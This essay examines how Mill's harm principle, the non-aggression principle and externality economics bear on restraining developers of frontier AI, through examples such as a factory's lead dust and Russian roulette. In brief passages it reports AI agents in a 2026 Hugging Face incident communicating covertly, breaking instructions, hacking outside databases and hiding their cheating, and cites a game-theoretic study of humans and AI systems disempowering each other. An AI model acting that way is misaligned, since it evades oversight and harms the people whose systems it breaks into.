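# Arguing to libertarians that catastrophic AI risk is a rights violation or an unpaid externality

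## What the argument says and which libertarians it addresses

Libertarianism is a family of political views that put individual liberty and private property first, and that allow force only to defend them or for a few state functions such as police, courts and an army. Libertarians tend to oppose laws that restrict new technology, and many oppose restrictions on artificial intelligence too. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think this is a mistake by libertarians' own principles. They argue that the companies building the most powerful AI systems endanger everyone else without asking, and that a libertarian should object for much the same reason she would object to a neighbour who takes target practice across her garden.

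People have based this argument on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, the non-aggression principle, and the economics of externalities. These versions sound alike and are easy to confuse, but they differ on what counts as a wrong and what anyone may do about it. Someone who accepts one version can therefore have good reasons to reject the others.

### The danger in question

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that misuse of AI systems, or loss of human control over them, causes mass death or comparable irreversible damage. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.

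Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who calls himself a classical liberal, gives a hypothetical example of misuse in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. A malicious user uses a model released by the AI company Anthropic to attack critical computer systems and does $5 trillion of damage. Ball values the whole company at $800 billion, so the victims could never recover most of their losses from it.

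On loss of control, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe a conflict between humans and the AI systems themselves. Using game-theoretic models, they argue that present law would probably trap the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to attack, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. An attack here means permanently disempowering or destroying the other side.

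Many people believe in the first danger but not the second. Ball is sceptical of existential risk, and so is the Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose title refers to estimates of the probability of AI doom. In discussing the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the essay describes agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) that communicated covertly, broke their instructions, hacked into outside databases and hid their cheating. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but says that software can do terrible damage without any. An advocate can therefore make much of the case to a listener who thinks rogue machines are science fiction.

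### Three principles

The harm principle, from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others; his own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason. Mill meant the rule to cover the pressure of public opinion as well as legal penalties. The conduct must be "calculated to produce evil to some one else", where "calculated" means "likely", an older sense of the word. Any interference must serve to prevent harm to others, but that alone does not make it wise.

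The non-aggression principle forbids anyone to initiate force, or the threat of it, against another's person or property. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), the economist Murray Rothbard, for decades the leading voice of American libertarianism, argued that the invasion of person or property must be concrete and physical. He attacked Mill's word "harm" as too vague to base a law on. If Bob wins the woman Jim was about to marry, he does Jim great harm, and a firm that brings out a better razor blade harms the firm that sells the old one. In Rothbard's view, the law may not stop Bob or the firm, because neither has invaded anyone's person or property. The principle binds governments too, which is why its adherents regard taxation as theft.

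An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and is not reflected in its price. Calling something an externality does not imply that anyone has done wrong. Economists usually want to "internalise" a harmful externality by making whoever causes the cost pay it, then letting them decide whether the activity is still worthwhile. Rothbard rejected this approach too. He thought costs were subjective, so one person's could not be added to another's, and he saw no reason why efficiency should determine what the law forbids.

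### The factory next door

Suppose a factory opens beside a family's house, and lead dust from its chimney drifts into the garden where a small child plays. All three principles count against the factory's owner, but in different ways.

For a follower of Mill, society may clearly interfere, because the owner's conduct is likely to injure someone else. It need not wait until the child is ill. A compulsory filter, a limit on emissions, closure and public disgrace are all permissible in principle, and society has to choose among them by weighing what each would achieve against its drawbacks.

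The non-aggression principle at first seems harsher on the factory owner. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski points out in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Libertarianism and pollution* that polluting means physically invading another person's body or property without consent. If all such invasion is wrong, the owner must stop, however much the town needs the factory and however little dust it emits. But car exhaust and the noise of a garage band are also invasions, and Zwolinski adds that breathing out is too. He thinks this difficulty should push libertarians back from absolute rights towards the more moderate liberalism of Adam Smith and David Hume.

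Rothbard had tried to escape it by distinguishing pollution that people can perceive from pollution they can't. Dust that they can see, smell or touch is an invasion in itself, and a court should order it to stop and award damages. Imperceptible particles count as an invasion only if the victim proves beyond reasonable doubt that they are harmful and came from the defendant. As an exception, a factory that was already emitting dust over empty land has acquired a right to continue at the same level, and a family that builds there later has to put up with it. So the parents in our case win at once if the dust settles visibly on the windowsill. If it is too fine to see, they must prove that lead from this particular chimney is harming their child, and the harm may be done before they can prove it.

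In a longer paper, Zwolinski (2014) surveyed attempts by Rothbard, Robert Nozick and Eric Mack to solve this problem. He judged none entirely successful, but noticed that they converge on an ideal of "live and let live". *Pollution and Minimizing Aggression*, a libertarian reply to Zwolinski, argues that a ban on pollution burdens people just as pollution does. It concludes that the aim should be to minimise aggression overall through a compromise in which one side may owe the other damages, which is close to how an economist would handle the case.

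The economist would start with what the damage costs. Suppose the dust does $300,000 of damage a year and a filter would cost $80,000 a year. An owner who pays nothing for the damage has no financial reason to fit the filter, but he will fit it if he has to pay the $300,000. If the filter costs $500,000 a year, he will pay the charge instead, and lead will keep falling on the garden. The economist has no objection to this as long as the factory still makes a profit and the damage figure is right. A believer in natural rights would call it a forced sale of the child's health.

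Lead dust is an easy case because it crosses the fence every day and a doctor can measure it in the child's blood. An AI catastrophe is more like a tank of lead waste beside the fence that may never burst. Mill's follower now has to decide how likely a harm must be to justify interference, the economist has to put a price on a risk, and Rothbard's court has no invasion to judge yet.

### Who needs to be shown what

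Natural-rights libertarians hold that people have certain rights simply as human beings, before any government exists. The best-known statement of this view is Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person even for the sake of a very good end. On this view, a developer cannot excuse the danger of AI by pointing to the diseases it may cure, because that would sacrifice some people for the benefit of others, and a regulator cannot justify force against the developer just because it might save lives. To accept restraint as a form of defence, these libertarians need to be shown that the developer is violating somebody's rights.

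Nozick accepted a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud. Anarcho-capitalists such as Rothbard reject even that and would leave protection to private firms. Anyone making the argument to them must also describe a kind of restraint that does not depend on a state.

Consequentialist free-market liberals defend liberty and property by their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* gives the example of the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who values rights because legal systems that protect them produce more welfare, and who accepts that the state may take private property where this serves the general welfare. Others in this camp rely on Friedrich Hayek's point that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered through a society. A large enough expected loss will get their attention, but they will then want to know whether a particular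 rule would prevent more damage than it causes.

That second demand is harder to meet than it looks. *Who is advocating for regulations?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that some libertarians make an exception for AI because they expect it to kill everyone and want to buy time. It also gives a made-up example of when they should not. Someone expects advanced AI in ten years, with a 90% chance that it wipes out humanity and a 10% chance of a good future. Government intervention would delay it to twenty years from now and cut the chance of extinction to 80%. But three quarters of the remaining 20% would be an authoritarian dystopia, so the chance of a good future would fall to 5%. If this person thinks the dystopia is no better than extinction, she should oppose the intervention even though it makes extinction less likely.

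Classical liberals in Mill's line share the confidence in markets but give the state more to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* mentions public goods and even limited tax-funded welfare payments. They are probably the easiest audience to persuade, since they need to see only that the harm to others is serious and likely and that the remedy is proportionate. Ball, for example, opposes almost all AI regulation but supports state management of catastrophic misuse, partly because he regards such harms as "massive negative externalities" that developers have little incentive to prevent. This doesn't show that he accepts the whole argument, since he also appeals to national defence and to his expectation that the state will step in anyway and had better do so within limits.

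These groups overlap. Hayek, for example, usually counts as a classical liberal, but his reasoning leans consequentialist. In practice, knowing which step of the argument a listener rejects is more useful than knowing which label she prefers.

### The premises, and where each listener gets off

1. Developers of advanced AI expose other people to a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. Those other people have not consented to the risk.
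3. To expose people to such a risk without their consent is to wrong them, or at least to put a cost on them that the developers do not pay.
4. Private arrangements, such as bargaining, insurance and lawsuits for damages, cannot put this right.
5. So some restraint on developers is legitimate.

Premise 5 is really the conclusion. It has its own number because a libertarian can accept premises 1 to 4 and still reject it. She may think that nobody has the authority to impose the restraint, or that whoever imposed it would make things worse.

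Many libertarians of every school reject premise 1. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that Rothbard helped to found, maintains that there are better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. Ball complains that libertarians who fear state control of AI have mostly defaulted to denying that catastrophic risks exist, which he thinks is a bad strategy that will gain them little time. No libertarian principle requires this denial, because how dangerous AI systems are is a question of fact that a believer in absolute property rights can answer either way.

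Few people will contest premise 2 directly. Customers who pay for a chatbot have agreed to its terms of service, but that is not consent to a catastrophe, and most of the people at risk have not agreed even to those terms. Rothbard's exception for whoever came first does not obviously help the developers, since nearly everyone now alive was here before the developers were.

Natural-rights libertarians are most likely to reject premise 3. Rothbard allowed force only against an overt act that begins an invasion or threatens an imminent one, and a training run in a data centre does not look like either. Nozick left more room for prohibiting acts that are merely risky. Misuse raises a further problem, because the obvious aggressor is the person who launches the cyberattack, not the developer. Rothbard held that each individual answers only for his own acts. He would not even make employers pay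 for wrongs that their employees commit at work, so he would hardly make a developer pay for a customer's crimes. Sceptical listeners find misuse easier to believe than loss of control, but it fits the non-aggression principle less well because a human criminal comes between the developer and the harm.

Consequentialists are more likely to accept the milder version of premise 3, which refers to an unpaid cost, and to dispute premise 4. The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* reports a Washington Post editorial that takes this position, arguing that AI models are products and that the threat of ruinous damages should be enough to make their makers careful. The same article quotes the columnist Ezra Klein's reply that punishing those responsible won't help once AI has run amok. Ball's example of a $5 trillion attack and an $800 billion company also supports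 Klein's point, since a company can't lose more than it has.

Classical liberals usually resist premise 5. In *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, another Cato piece, Rikki Schlott shares the public's worry about AI but expects the sudden populist passion behind it to produce quick fixes that could backfire. Ball fears that the national-security agencies will try to keep advanced AI for themselves, so he wants private institutions to stand between the state and the developers. An anarcho-capitalist will reject premise 5 outright if "restraint" means regulation by a government agency, but could accept a court order against a particular developer if the court was not part of the state and the plaintiff had proved an invasion.

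## Starting from Mill's harm principle

Mill is the easiest starting point because he explicitly accepts that a risk can be enough to justify interference. In *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, he gives the example of a policeman who drinks. The policeman's drinking is his own affair when he is off duty, but Mill would punish him for being drunk at work, even if no harm had come of it yet. Once conduct carries "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public, Mill treats it as a matter of morality or law rather than liberty. His inclusion of the public helps the advocate, because an AI developer endangers people in general rather than any particular person.

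Mill contrasts definite risk with "merely contingent" injury, which he says society can tolerate for the sake of freedom. He is referring to people whose vices hurt mainly themselves and affect others only indirectly, by setting a bad example or making themselves less useful. Training an AI model is not a private vice, so a critic would have trouble calling AI risk contingent in this sense. A stronger objection is to ask what makes a risk definite.

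### Why harm is not enough

In the next chapter Mill warns that although only damage to others, or the probability of it, can justify interference, it does not always do so. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* points out that Mill weighs the general welfare only after someone has shown that the conduct is harmful. An advocate who proves that AI developers endanger other people has therefore shown that society may consider restraining them, but still has to show that it should.

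Edwards (2014), in *Harm Principles*, argues that no plausible version of the harm principle could make harm sufficient to justify coercion, because coercion must also meet other conditions, such as that the law be public and clear and respect privacy and freedom of expression.

One of Mill's own examples is a competitive examination, where whoever does best gains by other people's loss. Mill gives the losers no right to be spared that loss, because he thinks everyone is better off when people pursue their aims undeterred by such losses. He thinks society should step in only when someone wins by fraud, treachery or force.

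The sale of poisons is closer to AI misuse. If people bought poison only to commit murder, Mill would ban it. But they also buy it for innocent purposes, so he would have the seller label the bottle and record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. He rejects requiring every buyer to have a doctor's certificate, because that would always make poison more expensive and would sometimes keep it from people with a good use for it. He also warns that governments are far more likely to abuse the power to prevent crime than the power to punish it, since almost any freedom makes some crime easier.

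The criminal who comes between the AI developer and the harm is a serious problem for Rothbard but a much smaller one for Mill, who can justify regulating poison sales without showing that the seller is a poisoner. However, a register of poison sales works by making it hard to misuse poison without getting caught. That may deter someone who would kill for an inheritance, but it will do less to deter someone who wants to kill a million people and does not expect to survive. Mill was also writing about a product that kills a few people at a time.

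In the last example, a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill would let anyone seize him and turn him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely dangerous, people may warn him but not stop him, because only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. A libertarian could quote this against precautionary bans, and it is a good argument where people risk only themselves, but an AI developer puts everyone else at risk too.

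### Feinberg's way of weighing a risk

Mill does not explain how likely or how serious a danger has to be. The legal philosopher Feinberg (1984) tried to fill this gap in *Harm to Others*, the first volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*. He counts something as harm only if it both sets back a person's interests and wrongs that person. Feinberg (1986) explains in *Harm to Self* that the bare principle is too vague to guide a legislator on only moderately probable harms, so he supplements it with what he calls mediating maxims.

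Under these maxims, the graver a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be before the state may forbid the conduct that risks it. The legislator weighs the size of the risk, which combines gravity and probability, against the value of the conduct to the person who engages in it and to everyone else. An ambulance driver may therefore reasonably drive at a speed that would be criminal for a joyrider. *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, an earlier essay by Feinberg, expresses this weighing in one adjective when it allows the law to prevent harm or the "unreasonable" risk of harm.

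Some philosophers object to any weighing of one person's danger against another's benefit. Fried (2015), a legal scholar, argues that they have not produced a coherent rule for risky conduct that avoids such weighing.

Feinberg meant his test only for the criminal law. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that he thought criminal penalties differ from taxes in kind as well as in degree. A tax or a duty to pay damages might still be justified if the test rules out a criminal ban, and Mill's principle applies to all three.

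### A training run at two levels of risk

Suppose a company wants to train a frontier model, one at the leading edge of AI, and a catastrophe caused by the model would kill 100 million people. Nearly all of them would have had no say in the decision to train it, so their deaths would be a wrong as well as a setback to their interests. The harm would also be so grave that, on Feinberg's test, even a low probability could justify a ban.

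Multiplying the deaths by the probability gives a rough idea of the size of the risk, though Feinberg's maxims are not a formula. If a catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the average toll is 1 million deaths at a 1 in 100 chance and 100 deaths at a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

To weigh the benefits simply, we can count only the lives the model saves by speeding up medical research. If the risk is 1 in 1,000,000, the model has to save more than 100 people to outweigh it. A small improvement in diagnosis might do that, so a ban looks unreasonable. If the risk is 1 in 100, the model has to save more than 1 million. Someone who expects it to bring forward a cure that saves 5 million people will think the risk worth running, while someone who expects only slightly better software and advertisements will want to forbid the model. They agree about the principle and the danger but reach opposite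 verdicts because they disagree about what the model is good for.

The right figure for the benefits also depends on what the company would do instead. Suppose the cure would save 500,000 people a year for ten years, after which other researchers would have found it anyway, and one more year of safety work would cut the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. A permanent ban would result in 5 million deaths and avoid an average of 1 million, so it fails the test. The year's delay would result in 500,000 deaths and avoid an average of 990,000, so it passes. An advocate who asks only for the delay can accept nearly everything the developer claims about the benefits.

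Feinberg's official statement of the principle includes a comparison of this sort. *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* (Duff and Marshall, 2015) quotes it as requiring that a prohibition be effective in preventing harm, and that there be no equally effective means at no greater cost to other values. The effectiveness requirement also lets a developer reply that stopping one company prevents very little if a rival will train the same model next month.

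A legislator, though, makes rules for every such training run. If fifty runs each carry an independent 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39%. If each run's chance is 1 in 1,000,000, the chance of at least one is about 1 in 20,000.

Duff and Marshall distinguish a principle that allows the state to criminalise harmful conduct from one that allows it to criminalise conduct whenever doing so prevents harm. Speed limits fit the second principle better, because they catch some drivers who were endangering nobody. A limit on large training runs would also catch some careful developers, since most of those runs would hurt nobody. Mill's text supports both principles, so a libertarian who accepts only the first, narrower one can demand proof that a particular run is dangerous.

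She may also worry that a grave enough harm will justify almost any restriction, and American legal history gives her some reason to. In the *Dennis* case, a prosecution of Communist leaders, Judge Learned Hand asked whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the restriction on speech. Middle Tennessee State University notes in its account of the case that, under this test, even a small probability of harm could justify suppressing speech. Feinberg's test is open to the same abuse if the person applying it sees little value in the conduct.

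### Whether an unquantified risk is "definite"

Nobody knows whether the probability is closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000. Does that uncertainty stop the risk from being definite in Mill's sense?

Mill does not define "definite", but his examples suggest that it means "specific" rather than "measured". Nobody had calculated the odds that a drunken policeman would let a burglar escape, but the risk is definite because anyone can describe the danger, who faces it and how it would come about. In chapter 5 Mill drops the adjective and writes of "probability of damage".

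On this reading, misuse more plausibly counts as definite than loss of control does, because it is fairly easy to describe how a criminal could use a capable model to attack a power grid. Explaining how loss of control would lead to catastrophe takes more steps, and more of them are disputed. In the Hugging Face incident, agents did break their instructions and hide what they were doing, which makes some of the early steps concrete, but much more would have to happen to cause mass death.

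A critic can also ask what a "1 in 100 chance" of AI catastrophe means. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* contrasts two accounts of probability. On the relative-frequency account, a coin has a 0.5 probability of landing tails because the share of tails approaches 0.5 over a long series of tosses. There is no series of AI catastrophes to count, so that leaves subjective probability, which measures how strongly somebody believes something. On that account, an event has no single true probability.

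This objection would also apply to a newly designed bridge, which has no record of collapses, yet an engineer who finds a cracked girder in it knows that it is unsafe. The advocate's case is weaker because nobody can yet inspect an AI model as reliably as a girder, and well-informed people disagree about what they would find. To show that society has authority over the case, she must explain how the harm would happen, but she doesn't need an exact probability. Quoting an expert's percentage is no substitute for that explanation. To apply Feinberg's test, she also needs at least a rough range of probabilities, since the test may give opposite answers at the two ends of the range.

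### Who has consented

Mill exempts conduct that need not affect other people "unless they like", provided they are adults of ordinary understanding. Feinberg similarly holds that a setback does not wrong someone who has consented to it. Many people use AI systems or make money from them, so a developer might say that these people have accepted the risk.

Some of the people exposed to catastrophic AI risk may have consented to it. An investor who has read the warnings, believes there is a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe and buys shares in the company anyway can hardly complain on her own behalf. But benefiting from a technology is not the same as consenting to its risks. A patient whose hospital uses AI to read scans may benefit without having chosen anything. If a benefit counted as consent, a company could acquire the right to endanger people by giving them gifts.

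Even the investor can consent only for herself. Mill lets people settle by agreement what concerns "no persons but themselves", and he notes that the law does not hold people to agreements that violate the rights of third parties. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) gives a small example from software design. Alice may agree to share a group photograph, but an app that acts for her should also get the agreement of the other people in the photograph.

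Suppose, generously, that 1 billion of the world's 8 billion people had given full and informed consent, and that a catastrophe would kill people at random. The higher risk would still cause an average of 875,000 deaths among people who had not consented, out of 1 million in total. Many of those people would be children too young to consent.

The same paper holds that, ideally, everyone an action might harm should consent to it. Neither Mill nor Feinberg demands that much, and if every driver needed the consent of every pedestrian, nobody could drive. For them, a lack of consent leaves an action open to interference, but deciding whether to interfere still requires weighing its risks against its benefits to everyone. A cancer patient who may not have agreed to the risk of a catastrophe also hasn't agreed to wait longer for a cure.

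### Why lost jobs do not belong in the argument

Unemployment does not belong on the list of harms under the harm principle, even though it is easier to imagine than a catastrophe. A translator who loses her clients to a chatbot is in the same position as Mill's disappointed examination candidate. She has lost income she had good reason to expect, but nobody has violated her rights unless the chatbot's maker won those clients by fraud.

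Counting her loss also distorts Feinberg's test, under which a very likely harm can justify a ban even if it is not especially grave. Job losses are much more likely than a catastrophe, so they could justify a ban by themselves, and the same reasoning would have justified banning the power loom. Holtug (2002) argues more generally that if any negative effect on a person can count as harm, the principle no longer protects liberty. He also argues that no definition of harm saves the principle, which is a problem for everyone who relies on Mill, whatever they think of AI.

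Mill excludes competitive losses because competition serves the general interest. Someone could argue that competition would stop serving the general interest if machines took over nearly all human work within a few years. But that is a separate argument about the value of competition, and whoever makes it has to defend it without appealing to the 100 million deaths.

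## Showing that a risk can violate rights before anyone is hurt

Mill would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty even if nothing went wrong, because he was asking what society may prevent. Natural-rights libertarians ask the narrower question of whether one person has invaded what belongs to another. If an AI company trains a dangerous model and nobody gets hurt, it is not obvious that the company has invaded anything.

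Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping woman and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and she never finds out. Hardly anyone, libertarian or not, would say he had a right to do it. But if he wronged her merely by exposing her to a chance of death, a motorist who drives past her house also wrongs her, since he might have a stroke at the wheel and crash into it.

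The anarcho-capitalist economist David Friedman put this difficulty to his fellow libertarians in *The Machinery of Freedom*. Firing a powerful laser at a neighbour's front door plainly violates the neighbour's property rights. A torch beam differs only in strength, so if every trespass violates rights, however slight, nobody may switch on a light that a neighbour can see. Small probabilities raise the same problem. A pilot who takes off might crash into any house within range, so on a strict view he would need permission from everyone who lives in those houses.

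The philosopher Peter Railton used this difficulty to object to natural property rights in general. In "Locke, Stock, and Peril" (1985), he argued that boundaries strict enough to keep out pollution and risk would forbid much of ordinary life, while looser boundaries would allow dangers that nobody should have to put up with.

An advocate who wants to call AI development aggression therefore needs a test that counts the roulette player and the AI developer as aggressors, but not the motorist. A libertarian must also be able to accept the test for reasons unrelated to AI.

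### Why paying for the damage is not always enough

Nozick (1974) discusses this problem in the chapter "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk" of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He pictures a person's rights as a line around her, and a border crossing is an act that crosses this line without her consent. Before he gets to risk, he asks why anyone should ever forbid a border crossing rather than let people cross and make them pay. An AI developer might well prefer to pay, since it could then go ahead now and compensate people later.

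The answer depends partly on how much the crosser pays. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened. Market compensation is what she would have got by bargaining beforehand, which is usually more. Suppose a film company wants to use a woman's garden for a day. She would accept $100 or more, and the company would pay up to $1,000. If they negotiate, they will settle somewhere in between. If the company may use the garden without her consent and pay full compensation, she gets $100 and the company keeps the other $900 of value. Nozick thinks this division is unfair, and that the only reliable way to find the market price is to negotiate.

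Nozick then turns to fear. He imagines a man who hears that someone slipped outside a house, broke an arm and collected $2,000, and who thinks this a good bargain. Then a stranger tells the man, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I will give you $2,000." The man will probably spend the month jumping at noises. The stranger could pay him extra for the fear, but nobody will pay the other people who were frightened but never attacked. Nozick says that such a wrong has a public component, because allowing it frightens people besides the victim. He contrasts it with private wrongs, which people don't fear if they know they will be fully compensated. Nozick says he wouldn't lie awake worrying that someone might borrow his car next month if they would compensate him for all the inconvenience.

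Nozick argues that nobody could get around this by promising to pay everyone who felt afraid, because almost nobody could afford to and people would still worry about threats they hadn't heard of. Paying the world's 8 billion people just $100 each would cost $800 billion, which is what Ball thinks all of Anthropic is worth.

Fear is a shaky basis for a case against AI. People fear some harmless things and ignore some deadly ones, and Nozick notes that a risk may be too small to frighten anyone even when the harm would be terrifying if it were certain. To avoid banning whatever people happen to dislike, he requires that an act cross somebody's border before we consider forbidding it. Fear can then explain why we should forbid a crossing instead of charging for it, but it can't show that there has been a crossing. Yet a few pages later he suggests that imposing a risk might itself count as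 a crossing, perhaps because people know about it and are afraid. Together, these two claims are nearly circular. He also admits that the argument from fear does not go very deep if people who grew up among such risks would learn to live with them.

Two of Nozick's other reasons are brief but matter more for AI. First, some injuries, most obviously death, may be impossible to compensate. A rule that allows injuries only if the victim is compensated would in effect forbid these, because nobody can meet the condition. Second, Nozick asks how someone about to cross a border can know that the compensation won't be more than he can pay. A company whose product might do trillions of dollars of damage cannot know this.

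But all of these reasons concern acts that do cross a border. The developer can still reply that it hasn't crossed one.

### Looking for a line on the scale of probability

Nozick asks how small a chance of violating someone's rights is already a violation. A natural proposal is to forbid any act whose expected harm to a person, meaning the harm multiplied by its probability, exceeds a fixed amount. But that amount is hard to choose because the natural-rights tradition sets no minimum harm. It holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights.

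If we value a life at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone does as much expected harm as stealing a penny. A man who drives past the same pedestrians every morning may well exceed that over a year, so drawing the line between permissible risks and rights violations at a penny could forbid his driving. If the line is at $5 instead, he may keep driving, but then someone has to explain why he may impose $5 of expected harm on a woman when he may not take a penny from her purse. Nozick finds it hard to imagine a principled way for the tradition to draw the line.

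In practice, people also consider what a risky activity is for. Nozick observes that mining or running trains may put a passer-by in as much danger as compulsory Russian roulette would if the gun had enough chambers. We allow trains because we think they are valuable enough, and an AI developer would want the same treatment. But this reasoning weighs one person's danger against other people's benefit, which rights as side constraints were supposed to rule out. Somebody also has to do the weighing, and Nozick concedes that without a state nobody has the means or the authority to do it.

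Small risks can also add up, so a thousand acts may be alarming together even if each is too safe to worry anyone. If a different person performs each act, no single person is to blame for the total risk, and banning all the acts would be stricter than necessary. Half a dozen AI companies could each use the same excuse, that none of them is to blame for the total.

Nozick sees three ways to treat a risky act. People may forbid it and punish it even if it turns out to be harmless. They may allow it on condition that the risk-taker compensates anyone he actually injures. Or they may allow it on condition that he compensates everyone he endangers, injured or not. Compensating only the injured seems impossible when the victim dies, so Nozick suggests that the risk-taker pay a large sum to the victim's estate. People could sell the right to that sum to a company while they were still alive, so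 everyone would get some money for the danger in advance. This might work for road deaths, but extinction would leave nobody to pay or collect the money, so an AI developer would have to pay 8 billion people beforehand or else stop.

Nozick's closest example to AI is a brief one about a manufacturer who wants to use an efficient but very risky process that is harmless if all goes well. Nozick asks whether the people who live near the factory must compensate the manufacturer for not being allowed to use it. He answers "Surely not," although he thinks people do owe compensation when they forbid certain other risky acts. He takes it for granted that the neighbours may stop the manufacturer, which supports the advocate's argument, but he never explains how risky a process has to be before they may stop it.

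### The difference between attacking and endangering

Rothbard requires an overt act, so his test does not depend on how probable the harm is. He applies his strict standard of proof to suits for damages in general, not only to those over invisible pollution, because a court that makes someone pay is using force against that person. The plaintiff must prove a strict causal chain from the defendant's act to the invasion, and a statistical correlation is not enough.

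This handles the simple cases well. Aiming a loaded revolver and pulling the trigger is an overt act, and driving past a house is not an attack on it. But by the same standard, the AI developer isn't attacking anyone either, because its engineers are running calculations on the company's own machines with electricity it has bought. If the model later helps to cause a disaster, the survivors may sue, provided they can prove that this model did it and can overcome Rothbard's rule that nobody is liable for another person's crimes. When AI agents break into someone's computers, as happened at Hugging Face, there is at least an invasion to sue over, but after a catastrophe the proof would come too late to be much use.

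A follower of Rothbard can admit all this and still think the alternative is worse, because any government can find something its citizens fear. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, quotes Rothbard's 1977 complaint that once people may use force against activities merely because they are "risky", "the sky is the limit".

Warren, a philosopher at Stanford, largely agrees but draws the line more carefully, separating actions that we can reasonably judge to be the start of a border crossing from actions that only make one more likely. An armed robber breaking into a house is an example of the first kind, even though his gun might turn out to be unloaded or a toy. A group of known robbers meeting for pizza is an example of the second. Warren rejects defining aggression by a threshold of probability. He also objects that Nozick would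 let people forbid procedures simply because they don't know how reliable those procedures are. This objection applies directly to AI, because the size of most of the danger is unknown, and a rule against everything that nobody has shown to be safe would forbid most new things.

The developer means no harm, so in one way a training run looks more innocent than the robbers' pizza meal. But the meal is harmless because the robbers may still decide not to rob anybody, and if a model escapes human control, there may be no later human decision that could prevent the harm. This gives the advocate an argument about loss of control that she doesn't have about misuse, where a criminal still has to choose to attack. Warren leaves room for this argument. He admits in a footnote that his idea of an aggressive action would not obviously cover bans on drunk driving or dangerous science experiments, and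 training a frontier model is much more like a dangerous experiment than an armed robbery.

Warren also distinguishes three views of how strong rights are:

- On the absolute view, crossing someone's border without informed consent is always wrong.
- On the bounded view, it is wrong except where consent is impossible to obtain but the person would surely give it, where a moral catastrophe is imminent, or where a crossing prevents another crossing.
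- On the restricted view, which Warren attributes to Nozick, there are further exceptions, such as stopping a risky act and compensating the person stopped.

The absolute view can work against the advocate, because it sets the strictest limits on what people may do to each other, and those limits also protect the developer. If training a model crosses nobody's border, the view forbids anyone to stop it by force, even to save the world. Warren's example is Professor Evil, who designs a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. Someone who holds the bounded view may stop him because catastrophe is imminent. Warren is at least sympathetic to stopping him as an aggressor, and remarks that it would be all right to kill a mad scientist to save the world, but not to torture an innocent child to save it.

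Unlike Professor Evil, an AI company doesn't want to destroy anything, and the start of a training run doesn't by itself show that a catastrophe is imminent. A libertarian who holds the bounded view could therefore reject a general limit on training but still agree to shut down a particular model that was already slipping out of control.

The developer may also try to use the exceptions. It could argue that, since it cannot ask 8 billion people for permission, it may assume they would agree for the sake of the medical benefits. Warren's model for this exception is a doctor treating an unconscious passenger on a plane. The doctor can be nearly certain that the passenger would agree. The developer has no such certainty, and many people who are able to answer have already said no.

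### How to forbid some risks without forbidding everything

The absolute view also brings back the difficulty with the motorist. Robert Paul Wolff, a left-wing anarchist whom Warren quotes, pointed out that to be consistent, Nozick would have to forbid every border crossing without consent, which would "immobilize us all". Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

The problem is particularly severe for anyone who believes in a right against risk itself. Warren notes that more theorists came to accept such a right after Nozick, and names Judith Jarvis Thomson, David McCarthy and Fei Song as examples. The right appeals to them because it easily explains what the roulette player did wrong, which was to endanger the sleeping woman. But unless the right is limited, the motorist violates it too. One way to limit it is to count only serious risks, but then somebody has to decide which risks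 are serious, and Nozick's problem returns. Another is to let the benefits of an activity outweigh the right, though a strict libertarian will answer that other people's benefits cannot outweigh a right in her sense.

The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack tries to avoid paralysis by appealing to the purpose of rights. In "Elbow Room for Rights" (2015), he argues that rights exist to let people live in their own way, so it would be self-defeating to define them so strictly that nobody could use his own property without violating his neighbour's. People should therefore have to tolerate the minor intrusions of ordinary life. This argument excuses the motorist but not the roulette player, because people don't need to fire guns at each other's heads to live in their own way.

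An AI developer seems to do badly here, because almost everyone could go on living much as they do now if nobody trained another frontier model. The developer can reply that almost everyone could also have gone on living without cars in 1900, and that the freedom to try new things with one's own equipment is part of the elbow room people need. This reply is good for an ordinary invention, but less convincing for an experiment that might kill other people and so end their freedom to live in their own way.

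In "Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory" (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher looked at whether the people involved endanger one another equally. In his example, two pilots in the same airspace expose each other to about the same danger of a collision, but the people on the ground pose no comparable danger to a pilot flying above them. Fletcher would therefore make the pilot pay if he crashed on them, even if he had flown carefully.

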